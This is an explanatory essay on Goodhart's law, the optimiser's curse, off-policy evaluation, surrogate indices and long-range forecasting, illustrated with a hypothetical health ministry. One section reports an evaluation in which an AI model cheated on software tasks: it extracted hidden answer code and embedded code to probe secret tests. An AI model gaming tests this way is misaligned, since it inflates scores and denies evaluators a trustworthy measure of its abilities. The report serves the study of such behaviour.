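The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is closely related to the optimiser's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. If the ministry rewards the district with the largest fall in registered deaths, it will partly reward a mild influenza season. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayesian correction deals with it.

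In the extremal variant, optimisation moves the proxy outside the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Suppose the ministry moves d% of farm workers into building clinics, which saves a net 1,000d − 40d² lives because clinics save lives but smaller harvests cause deaths. Past programmes moved between 1% and 3% of workers. In that range the curve is almost a straight line, with about 900 lives saved per percentage point. An optimiser that extrapolates this line, and may move up to 30% of workers, will choose 30% and predict 27,000 lives saved. Moving 30% would cause 6,000 additional deaths, whereas moving 12.5% would save 6,250 lives.

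The relationship can also change abruptly at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that under-read once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Similarly, a registry that can process only 300 death certificates a day would report the same daily figure for a disaster that killed 300 people a day as for one that killed 900. An optimiser using its figures would treat the two as equally bad.

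Causal Goodhart effects occur when the government's own intervention changes the link between proxy and goal. They can occur even if the government fully understood the original link. Building many windmills in one place, for instance, slows the wind that made the place attractive. Similarly, a death normally leads to a certificate, which adds one to the death total. If the ministry closes rural registry offices to save money, fewer certificates reach the total, and the programme appears to save lives while just as many people die. The ministry could also alter the total directly, for example by counting only deaths that a laboratory has confirmed. The Lucas critique describes a related breakdown that works through people's expectations.

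A third kind of intervention acts on a shared cause of the proxy and the outcome. Well-staffed clinics weigh more babies and prevent more infant deaths, so the number of babies weighed is a fair proxy for survival. Once the ministry has fully staffed every clinic, the remaining differences in weighing reflect other things, such as how far families live from the clinic. The staffing may have saved many babies, but choosing further programmes by the number weighed would achieve little.

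The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own. A contractor who knows that the ministry will renew whichever programme reports the fewest deaths can offer its services only in districts where most deaths go unregistered. The ministry will then select for poor registration, even though nobody has falsified anything. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate category, cobra effects, for cases in which the government's own incentive creates the problem. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A hospital that earns a bonus for a low death rate, for example, can send dying patients home, which improves its figures and may shorten the patients' lives.

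How much damage a search does depends on how quickly large gaps between the measure and the goal become rare, that is, on the tail of the gap's distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Both are more likely when the tail is long.

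Suppose the simulator's fault is unrelated to how good a scheme is and the other errors are as before. An optimiser that scores 100 schemes will probably not encounter the fault, and its winner saves about 1,100 lives on average. One that scores 100,000 will choose among roughly ten faulty scores. Its winner appears to save over 50,000 lives but saves only about 700, fewer than the winner of the smaller search. If the fault were instead a failure to count certain deaths, the winner could easily be a scheme that kills people.

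### A measured case in software testing

A 2026 test of an AI model shows how much a score can depend on how such behaviour is treated. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR usually summarises its results with a figure called the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is the length of task a model can complete half the time. Length here means the time the task takes a human, not how far ahead the model can predict.

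METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

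| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which were among the most informative. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured rate depends partly on the test.

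The test shows that an AI system can find unintended routes to a high score, and that the resulting estimate can change by a factor of more than 20. Because the test concerned programming, it gives no direct estimate of how often an AI system would exploit a measure of deaths. METR could recognise many of the attempts in the test because each task had an intended solution. An evaluator of a ten-year health policy has no such solution to compare with, and a fall in registered deaths may look the same whether fewer people died or clerks stopped recording deaths.

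### Judging a new decision rule from old records

A government could let an AI system learn from records of past decisions and their results instead of from a simulator. The system would then have to use data produced under an old decision rule to estimate how well a new one would have worked. Machine-learning researchers call this off-policy evaluation, where "policy" means a decision rule.

The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to histories that the new rule would have been likely to produce. For each decision in a history, it divides the new rule's probability of making that decision by the old rule's, then multiplies these ratios to get the history's weight. Suppose the old rule chose between two measures, A and B, with equal probability every year, and the new rule would choose A 90% of the time. Each year with A contributes a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and each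 year with B contributes 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2.

After ten years, a history with A every time has a weight of 1.8^10, or about 357, while a history with five of each has a weight of about 0.006. Among 1,024 typical histories, one has A in all ten years and ten have it in nine. These eleven carry 74% of the total weight. Statisticians often summarise this imbalance with the effective number of records, which is the actual number divided by the average squared weight. For a single decision the average squared weight is ½ × 1.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 1.64, and for ten decisions it is 1.64^10, or about 141. Ten-year histories from 200 countries would therefore have an effective number of less than two. With 20 decisions, the effective number is about one for every 20,000 records.

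Liu, Tang and colleagues named this problem in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). The variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If the new rule always chooses A, only histories with A every time are useful, and these are one in 1,024. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes the same difficulty with patients' records, and adds that without intermediate signs of success, researchers must find whole sequences of treatment that match the new rule.

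Liu and colleagues address this by weighting the situations that a rule leads to, rather than whole histories. In their example, places are arranged in a circle. The old rule usually moves a person clockwise, and the new one moves them anticlockwise with the same probability. The two rules rarely produce the same journey, but by symmetry each rule takes people to every place equally often. The analyst can therefore judge the new rule by reweighting single steps, and the variance no longer multiplies as the journey gets longer.

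This method requires the analyst to estimate how often the new rule would lead to each situation. Tang et al. (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, warn that errors in this estimate can introduce a large bias, and they propose a correction that uses a second, separately learned model. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that over a fixed number of decisions, methods of this type do not always have a lower variance than ordinary importance sampling. The method is also hard to apply to countries because it relies on comparable situations recurring in the records, and a national economy with a given age structure, debt and climate may occur only once.

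Records of past decisions may also omit the reasons for them. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reports that a decision rule learned from hospital records recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This is probably because doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively and many of them die anyway, so the treatment looks harmful. Governments similarly send the most food to the districts with the worst hunger, so a system that learned from their records could estimate that food aid causes famine deaths.

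### Which decision deserves the credit

Even with suitable records, a system must work out which of many decisions produced a late result, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose that each year the hypothetical country of 10 million people chooses at random between two health measures, one of which saves 800 more lives in that year, and that the yearly noise is 2,400 deaths. If analysts see the deaths for every year, they need about 280 separate ten-year histories to detect the difference for one particular year's decision with 80% power. If they see only the total for the decade, they need about 2,900, because the total includes the noise of all ten years and the effects of the nine other choices.

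No country can supply thousands of its own decades, so researchers try to pass credit back one step at a time. They have the system learn a value for each combination of situation and action:

value now = this year's result + γ × value next year

The discount factor γ determines how much later results count. At 0.9, a death ten years away counts for 35% as much as a death today. A low γ makes learning easier because it gives less weight to distant, noisy outcomes, but a government that cares about deaths over a decade cares about those outcomes. With γ equal to 1, every death counts the same, and errors in the estimated values of later years carry back to earlier years at full size. If the system also assumes it will take the highest-valued action at every step, the optimiser's curse applies in every year, as it does in the branching plans.

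Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, use such values to estimate the effect of a lasting treatment from a short trial. Their method uses the trial to estimate how treatment changes people's condition from one period to the next, then chains these changes together. They tested it on simulated data. The method requires that the trial include both treated and untreated people in every relevant condition, and that the next period depend only on the present condition and treatment. The difference treatment makes must also follow the same pattern in later periods as in the trial. This last requirement is the hardest to defend for a national policy, because it rules out much of the drift and adaptation that make distant effects hard to predict.

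### Safer ways to search and what they cost

Robust optimisation replaces the single best guess about the world with a set of plausible models and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Suppose that a grain reform would save 8,000 lives according to one model and cause 3,000 deaths according to another, while a smaller reform would save 3,000 lives according to the first model and 2,000 according to the second. Robust optimisation chooses the smaller reform, which would save 5,000 fewer lives than the larger one if the first model is right.

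Much then depends on who chooses the set of models. Every reform looks deadly if the set includes every conceivable disaster, but a narrow set may leave out the true model. The worst case is also hard to estimate. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a test in a simulator of sepsis care, where researchers estimated the value of a risky new treatment rule from records made under a more established one. As they allowed for larger differences between the records and the world, one method's worst-case estimate fell from 0.546 to 0.381. Another's rose from 0.386 to 0.534 and then fell to 0.287. A worst case cannot improve when the range of possibilities widens, so the rise must be an estimation error.

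A system can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar options most. If the penalty is twice the standard deviation of the error, the well-tested vaccine programme scores 2,000 − 2 × 500 = 1,000 lives and the tax reform scores 6,000 − 2 × 3,000 = 0. Unlike shrinkage, which aims for estimates that are right on average, the penalty is meant to produce underestimates. It protects against the curse without requiring a prior for the true effects.

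Pessimism favours existing government policies. That is a poor default if the present policy is killing people, and it can be self-perpetuating, because an untried policy never produces the data that would reduce its penalty. Pessimism also fails to guard against errors that the system's uncertainty estimates leave out. The faulty simulator may report its 53,000 lives with a small margin of error, and a penalty based on that margin would barely lower the score.

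A third approach limits how hard the system searches. It could consider only 100 schemes, stop at the first one that meets a target, or draw at random from the highest-scoring 1%. Drawing from the top 1% makes any one scheme at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw from the whole list. The expected harm from undetected faults is therefore also at most 100 times as high, however large the errors in the scores.

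If ten of 100,000 schemes have faulty scores, they make up only ten of the 1,000 schemes in the top 1%. A scheme drawn at random from the top 1% would save about 1,200 lives on average, compared with 700 for the top scorer. If the simulator has no fault, however, the top scorer would save almost 2,000 lives, about 800 more than the random draw. A random draw is also safe only if most of the schemes on the list are reasonable.

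Limits on searching apply to people as well as machines. Officials carry out the search that the limit was meant to prevent if they repeat the draw until they get a scheme they like, or rerun the simulator with new settings whenever the result disappoints them. The same is true under process-based supervision, which judges an AI system by whether its reasoning looks sound, if officials keep asking for new proposals until one convinces them.

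## Trials followed for years and short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes

The most trustworthy evidence about a programme's long-run effects comes from randomised trials that follow participants for years, but such trials are rare. Bouguen, Huang and colleagues (2018) report in *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics* that economists ran thousands of randomised trials in poor countries over two decades. Bouguen and colleagues looked for trials, mainly of cash transfers and child health programmes, that had measured earnings or living standards roughly ten years after the start, and found 14, with follow-ups of 7 to 35 years.

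Tracing people is slow and expensive. In Guatemala, researchers found 60% of the participants in a nutrition trial 35 years after it began, and in Turkey they found about half the children from a trial of early teaching after 22 years. If the people lost from one group differ from those lost from the other, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. A Colombian scholarship trial avoided most of this problem because its researchers had valid identity numbers for 97% of the applicants and could look them up in official records, but few poor countries keep records that good.

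Governments also tend to give the programme to the comparison group before the long-run effects appear. Mexico's cash transfer programme, which paid families who sent their children to school and to clinics, reached the comparison villages just 18 months after the others. Comparing the two groups today shows the effect of an extra 18 months of payments, which is probably smaller than the effect of the whole programme. Trials that get a long follow-up may not be typical either, since funders are more likely to pay for one when the early results looked good.

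Early results have been a poor guide to later ones. In Uganda, a programme gave groups of young people about $400 each to start small businesses. After four years their earnings were 38% higher than those of the comparison group, but after nine years the comparison group had caught up. In India, very poor households that received an asset and 18 months of support were still ahead after seven years, and some of the gains had grown. A programme that keeps teenagers in school can lower their earnings at first, because students earn less than workers, so an early measurement may show a loss when the long-term effect is a gain. Bouguen and colleagues add that a temporary gain can still be worth having. Someone who buys a motorcycle with a grant and runs it as a taxi until it wears out has benefited, even if a survey in the tenth year shows no remaining gain.

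### Deworming in Kenya

Intestinal worms spread through contaminated soil and water and can leave children anaemic and tired. In 1998 a charity began giving deworming drugs to pupils in a district of western Kenya where infection was very common. The economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, who also co-wrote the review of long-run trials, studied 75 primary schools with more than 30,000 pupils. They divided the schools into three groups of 25, with one starting treatment in 1998, another in 1999 and the last in 2001. They assigned every third school on an alphabetical list to the same group, which is as good as a lottery if a school's place in the alphabet is unrelated to its pupils' prospects.

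Miguel and Kremer reported in 2004 that deworming drugs had cut school absence by about a quarter but had not improved test scores. Untreated children nearby also benefited, because treated pupils passed on fewer worms. If the drugs also cut infections in the comparison schools, the difference between treated and comparison schools is smaller than the full effect.

Researchers then traced a sample of the pupils into adulthood. Fifteen years after the start, according to the review by Bouguen and colleagues, those who had been treated earlier earned 13% more and consumed 23% more, with the gains concentrated among men. The survey had lost 16% of its sample. An analysis published in 2021 used surveys from up to 20 years after the start. In it, people who had received two or three extra years of treatment earned 13% more per hour and consumed 14% more than the rest.

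A paper released in 2023 found that deaths before the age of five were 22% lower among the children of pupils treated earlier, or about 17 fewer deaths per 1,000 births. Many of the pupils had no children yet when the programme was ten years old, so a government that judged it on deaths over a decade would have missed most of this effect. The result is surprisingly large for a few years of cheap pills, however, and it comes from a single trial in which researchers have tested for effects on many outcomes.

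The early analysis was publicly disputed in 2015, when epidemiologists re-ran it from the original data and found coding errors. Correcting these removed the apparent benefit to attendance at untreated schools between three and six kilometres away. Miguel and Kremer accepted the errors but argued that the benefits at shorter distances, and the main effect on attendance, held up. A second re-analysis split the data by year and found weaker evidence for better attendance, with a high risk of bias. Reviews that pool many shorter trials of mass deworming have also found little average effect on children's weight or school performance.

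The argument was about attendance rather than adult earnings, but attendance is the most obvious way the pills could have raised wages. Without a rise in attendance, the earnings result is harder to explain. It could be chance, but healthier children may also learn or work better. A campaign against hookworm in the American South early in the twentieth century provides some independent support. It preceded higher school enrolment, literacy and income some 30 years later in the places that had been most infected. Bernard notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommended deworming mostly on the evidence of the one Kenyan trial.

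### How a surrogate index works

Researchers would like to estimate long-run effects without waiting for them. Doctors often judge a treatment by a single proxy, such as tumour size instead of survival. Economists call such a proxy a surrogate. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine many surrogates, using data from a recent trial and a historical data set of different people. Both record people's backgrounds and early results, but only the trial records who received the treatment, and only the historical data set records the long-term outcome.

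The analyst first uses the historical data to learn how well early results predict the distant outcome. With S for the early results, X for background characteristics such as age, and Y for the distant outcome, the surrogate index is

index(s, x) = average of Y among people in the historical data with S = s and X = x

The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the trial and compares the groups:

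estimated long-run effect = average index of the treated − average index of the untreated

Suppose a government tests smaller classes and wants to estimate their effect on graduation years later. In historical records, graduation rates are 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points. The weights come from the records, so officials do not have to decide how much reading matters compared with mathematics.

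The estimate can even be more precise than measuring the long-term outcome directly. Between the test and graduation, pupils fall ill, move house or lose a parent, which adds noise to the real graduation figures, whereas the index averages over these events.

### When the assumptions fail

Besides a fair trial, the method relies on two assumptions. Surrogacy means that the treatment affects the distant outcome only through the measured early results, and that nothing unmeasured influences both those results and the distant outcome. Comparability means that early results predict the distant outcome in the same way for people in the trial as for those in the historical records.

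Smaller classes would break surrogacy if they also taught children patience, which tests do not measure but which helps them to graduate. If patience added 2 points to the graduation rate, the true effect would be 5.2 points and the index would still give 3.2. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising in which the index overestimates the effect. In the past, people who clicked on an informative advert often bought the product. A misleading advert can attract just as many clicks from people who have no interest in buying, so an index based on clicks alone would predict too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the website would reduce the error, as would using several tests in schools where teachers coach pupils for one. A system that searches for the treatment with the best index will tend to find whatever raises clicks most easily, as Goodhart's law suggests.

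Surrogacy also fails when a treatment continues after the early measurement, and this matters more for governments because they intend most of their policies to last much longer than that. Suppose a ministry pays poor families a food allowance for ten years and uses children's weight after one year as the early result. The historical records link weight to survival among children who never received an allowance, so the index predicts what would happen if the allowance stopped after the first year. Tran and colleagues show that the method in general estimates the effect of a treatment that lasts only until the early measurement.

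Comparability can fail when conditions change. If the records come from years of rapid growth, when a first job usually led to a steady career, an index built on them will overestimate the benefits of a job scheme in a recession.

Athey and colleagues also calculate how large the resulting errors can be. Let ρ be the share of people in the trial who received the treatment, and ρ(S) the share among people with early results S. Suppose that treated and untreated people with the same early results differ in the distant outcome by at most c. Leaving background characteristics aside, the error from a failure of surrogacy is then at most

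c × average of [ρ(S) × (1 − ρ(S))] ÷ [ρ × (1 − ρ)]

If half the people received the treatment and their early results look like those of the untreated half, ρ(S) is close to one half for everyone and the error can be as large as c. The error is at most 0.36c if the early results separate the treated from the untreated so well that ρ(S) is always either 0.9 or 0.1.

For comparability, let c be the largest gap between what the historical records predict for people with given early results and what actually happens to such people in the trial. The error is then at most

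c × average of |ρ(S) − ρ| ÷ [ρ × (1 − ρ)]

The possible error from a mistake in the historical relationship is close to zero when the treatment barely changes the early results, and 1.6c when ρ(S) is 0.9 or 0.1. Large early effects therefore limit the error from unmeasured channels but can magnify the error from a mistake in the historical relationship. The analyst still has to guess c, because the two data sets provide no way to test either assumption.

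### Tests against known results

Researchers can test the method on old trials by hiding the known long-run results and trying to recover them. Athey and colleagues did this with a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people received the programme and 1,040 did not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Without using that figure, the researchers built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other counties, ignoring who had received the programme there.

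| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Index estimate of the nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, and its standard error was 35% smaller. The early effect alone was almost twice the nine-year effect, because the comparison group gradually found work too. The index estimated the effect on average earnings at $239 a quarter, and the measured effect was $249.

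The test was fairly easy. The outcome was an average over 36 quarters, so after six quarters the researchers already knew a sixth of it. The counties were also in the same state and studied over the same period, although their populations differed. And the researchers needed the nine-year result to know that six quarters were enough and three were not. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have worked, so that researchers can use one to evaluate the next job programme. That would help with kinds of programme that many governments have tried.

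Bernard tested the method on cash payments to school students in two districts of Bogotá, using each district in turn as the historical record for the other. His estimates for year 12 were close to the measured effects when he used every early result, including whether students had entered higher education eight years after the start. When he used only secondary-school records, the estimates were near zero and far from the measured effects. He concluded that the method worked well over four or five years but poorly over about ten. Two of the three payment schemes also had roughly no long-run effect, which is easy to predict when early effects are close to zero.

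With two co-authors, Bernard then applied the method to nine long-run trials in poor countries. It underestimated benefits by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, whichever prediction technique they used. If incomes in a village typically differed from the average by $1,000, the underestimate would be $50. A related analysis of eight trials, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found an underestimate of 0.047 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.027, so it is not certain that the method is biased. The likely causes of any bias are missing early measurements and faults in the predictive model.

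Some researchers treat such estimates as a cautious lower limit on a programme's benefits, which is reasonable if the programme helps people. But if the index errs because it misses some of the channels through which a programme works, it will also understate the harm of a harmful programme.

In the nine trials, the standard errors of the index were on average 52% of those from the measured long-run outcomes. A biased but precise estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. With a bias of 0.05 standard deviations and standard errors about half as large, the index is more accurate on average only when the standard error from the measured outcome exceeds about 0.06, which in a simple trial means fewer than about 600 people in each group. Above that size, it is better to wait for the measured outcome if the government can.

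### What companies have learned from thousands of experiments

Online companies have far more experience of this problem than governments do, because they run so many experiments. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, worked with *The Boston Globe* on deciding which digital subscribers should get a discount. In August 2018 the newspaper cut the price for a random group from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The researchers used six months of payments and reading habits to predict later revenue, then used the predictions to derive a rule for targeting discounts. This rule did better than one based on short-term proxies, and its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a rule learned from actual revenue over 18 months. Over three years the approach should bring in $4–5 million more than the newspaper's previous practice.

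Choosing between options is easier than measuring an effect, because the estimates only have to rank the options correctly. The discount also ended after eight weeks, well before the early measurements did, so the problem of continuing treatments did not arise. In a second experiment, the newspaper kept giving some subscribers random offers to detect changes in how they responded. A government would need unusually strong political support to keep varying some people's pensions at random.

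Twenty-six specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities pooled their knowledge in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that a change with a good short-run effect seldom has a bad long-run one. At Netflix, the decision staff would have made after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The specialists also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate for a long-run effect, which is the short-run effect on the same measure.

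The Californian result, where that simple measure did badly, conflicts with this less than it seems to, because in Riverside, too, the early effect had the right sign at every stage in the table. But it didn't match the size of the long-term effect, which a government needs to know to weigh a programme against its cost.

Short-term and long-term effects sometimes go in opposite directions. When Facebook turned off some of its filters for clickbait and low-quality pages for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's by three months. Games that raise revenue aggressively show a similar pattern, because players eventually leave. In each case, the choice that raises the early figure harms something that takes longer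 to show. A public policy could do the same, for example by raising this year's harvest in a way that exhausts the soil.

Sigerson and colleagues also expect bias in indices built from historical records, since people who use a service heavily this month tend to use it heavily next year, for reasons unrelated to any change in the service. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods that relied on such records gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign. The specialists would rather use past experiments to learn how short-term measures relate to long-term outcomes, but few companies have enough long experiments. They concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

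Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, describe a way to predict an experiment's later effects from past experiments when there are enough of them. They used 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food delivery company, and treated each as a single observation. To predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects in the first 20 days, they select the past experiments with the most similar early effects and fit the relationship between early and later effects to those alone. The method does not require assumptions about the channels through which a treatment works, and the past experiments do not all have to resemble the new one. They report that it predicted more accurately than rival methods on the same data.

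The method needs at least as many past experiments as there are early measurements, and usually many more. It also assumes that new experiments come from the same general population as old ones. DoorDash had 196 past experiments to use, whereas the search for long-run trials in poor countries found 14, on subjects ranging from nutrition to scholarships.

### How fast uncertainty grows

The eight development trials also provide a rough estimate of how quickly predictions get worse as they reach further ahead. In the analysis that Rethink Priorities published, Bernard compared predictions of the same result made from different starting points. For instance, he could predict the ten-year effect of deworming on income from two years of data or from six. Using the same result matters because people may make long-range predictions only about things that are easy to predict.

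After correcting for the average bias, he found that the squared error grew by 0.0009 squared standard deviations a year. The 95% interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth. If the estimate is right, a prediction ten years ahead is typically off by √0.009, or about 0.09 standard deviations. At the top of the interval, it is off by 0.18, close to the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call a small effect. Many programmes have effects of about that size, so even slow growth in the error can hide them.

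Bernard then asked how much belief such predictions deserve, using the same kind of shrinkage that corrects the optimiser's curse. With 0.054 as the variance of true effects across these trials, the weight on a prediction t years ahead is

weight = 0.054 ÷ (0.054 + 0.0009 × t)

The weight is 86% at ten years, about 10% at 561 years and 1% at 6,168 years. If the error's growth speeds up or slows down instead of staying linear, the weight could reach 10% after 68 years or after 13,276. Twenty years of data are not enough to tell which is right, and Bernard calls the extrapolation heroic.

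The ten-year figure is more useful, but it comes from favourable conditions. The trials measured effects on individuals, the programmes were similar enough for an index to work, and researchers chose to follow them up. The average bias was known only because the true results were available. A prediction about a new kind of tax would have none of these advantages, so its error would probably grow faster.

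### Beyond the reach of trials

Effects on deaths are harder to detect in a trial than effects on earnings, because few people die in any given year. In the hypothetical country with 8 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a policy that prevents 1% of deaths lowers a person's chance of dying within ten years from about 8% to 7.92%. A trial would need roughly 1.8 million people in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting that difference.

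A trial that trains a few thousand people measures the effect of training when everyone else stays untrained. If a government trains the whole country, the graduates compete with one another for the same jobs. Part of the gain measured in the trial may have come from trainees getting jobs that other workers would otherwise have had.

The surrogate index does not help with one-off decisions, such as adopting a new currency or dissolving collective farms. It needs historical records of early results and later outcomes under similar conditions, and an unprecedented policy has none. Trials are also least suitable where the harm would be permanent, because no government can ethically assign districts by lottery to a risk of famine, and flooding a valley cannot be undone if the results are bad.

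Past policies sometimes create comparison groups by accident. Between 1911 and 1935, some American mothers received public pensions and others did not, and later research found that the sons of recipients lived about a year longer. Bouguen and colleagues value such cases but note that they are hard to find and depend on old records that poor countries often lack. Governments can also run trials on parts of a large policy, for instance to learn how farmers in a few districts respond to a guaranteed price. People, or AI models that have learned to predict trial results, must still combine the findings into a judgement about the whole country.

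## Forecasts by people and AI models compared with what happened

Researchers can test such judgements by collecting forecasts and later comparing them with events. State forecasts, which predict what will happen, are easier to check than causal forecasts, which predict what effect a policy will have. Researchers can find out whether Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon without knowing what would have happened under a different policy, but to check a causal forecast they need a trial or something close to one.

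### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Open Philanthropy looked for a record of long-range forecasting to learn how far it should trust forecasts ten or more years ahead when it chooses grants. Its report, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that little can be learned from past exercises, although many people made predictions about the year 2000.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. The two sources available to check it disagreed substantially, and one counted from age 15.

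Most forecasters also left out how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Few exercises included a simple baseline forecast, such as one that extends a past trend, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, the people who ran or funded the most prominent exercises never checked how accurate the forecasts were, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful.

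Official predictions about policies can have the same faults. Nobody could score a ministry's promise that a reform will "substantially improve health", because it has no date, number or probability. The ministry could instead predict, for example, a 70% chance that the reform will prevent at least 5,000 deaths by 2036.

### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored a set of forecasts that avoids most of these faults. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing political experts on predictions up to about five years ahead, also asked a few of them to look further ahead. Thirteen people in 1988 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, almost all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years and back the claim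 with a test explosion. Another round in 1997 had 34 people do the same and also judge 40 possible border changes through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues counted as specialists the people who had worked or written on the subject. There were four specialists on nuclear weapons in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and nine on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists. Each forecast received a Brier score, which is

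(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25. The last column of the table shows the score of a forecaster who always gives the frequency with which change actually occurred over the period. No one could have known that frequency in advance, so it is a demanding standard.

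| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | True frequency of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists were clearly better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from the others. When specialists put a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not simply raising the alarm more often. Specialists did no better than anyone else on borders.

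Forecasts were less accurate over longer horizons, and the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Some of that growth occurs because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. The last column allows for this. The specialists' error on nuclear weapons was about a third of the benchmark's at ten years and half at 25 years. The forecasters' error on borders was about two thirds of the benchmark's at ten years and almost nine tenths at 25 years, so by then their knowledge of particular countries added little.

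Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a nuclear bomb rest on better-defined principles than the causes of secession. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006. Some parts of policy are also more predictable than others. Everyone who will turn 65 in 2046 is already alive, so the number of future pensioners is much easier to predict than the effect of a pension reform on their health.

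The forecasters also had trouble with the way risk accumulates. If the yearly risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years implies

1 − 0.9² = 19% over ten years, and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% over 25 years

Most of those who started at 10% or more gave lower long-run figures than this formula produces, although nuclear specialists came closest to it. Officials who made the same mistake would underestimate the long-run risk of a policy that carries a 2% risk of a banking crisis every year, which adds up to about 18% over a decade.

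The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average of 5%, and the others gave 13%. No one used a nuclear weapon in that period, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. A single outcome can't show which estimate was closer to the real risk. The same problem arises in judging any policy that makes a rare disaster slightly more likely.

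Tetlock and colleagues list many weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, and participants spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale moved in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the nuclear results depend on what three countries did. The study is good evidence that some long-range forecasting skill exists, but we can learn little from it about how common that skill is.

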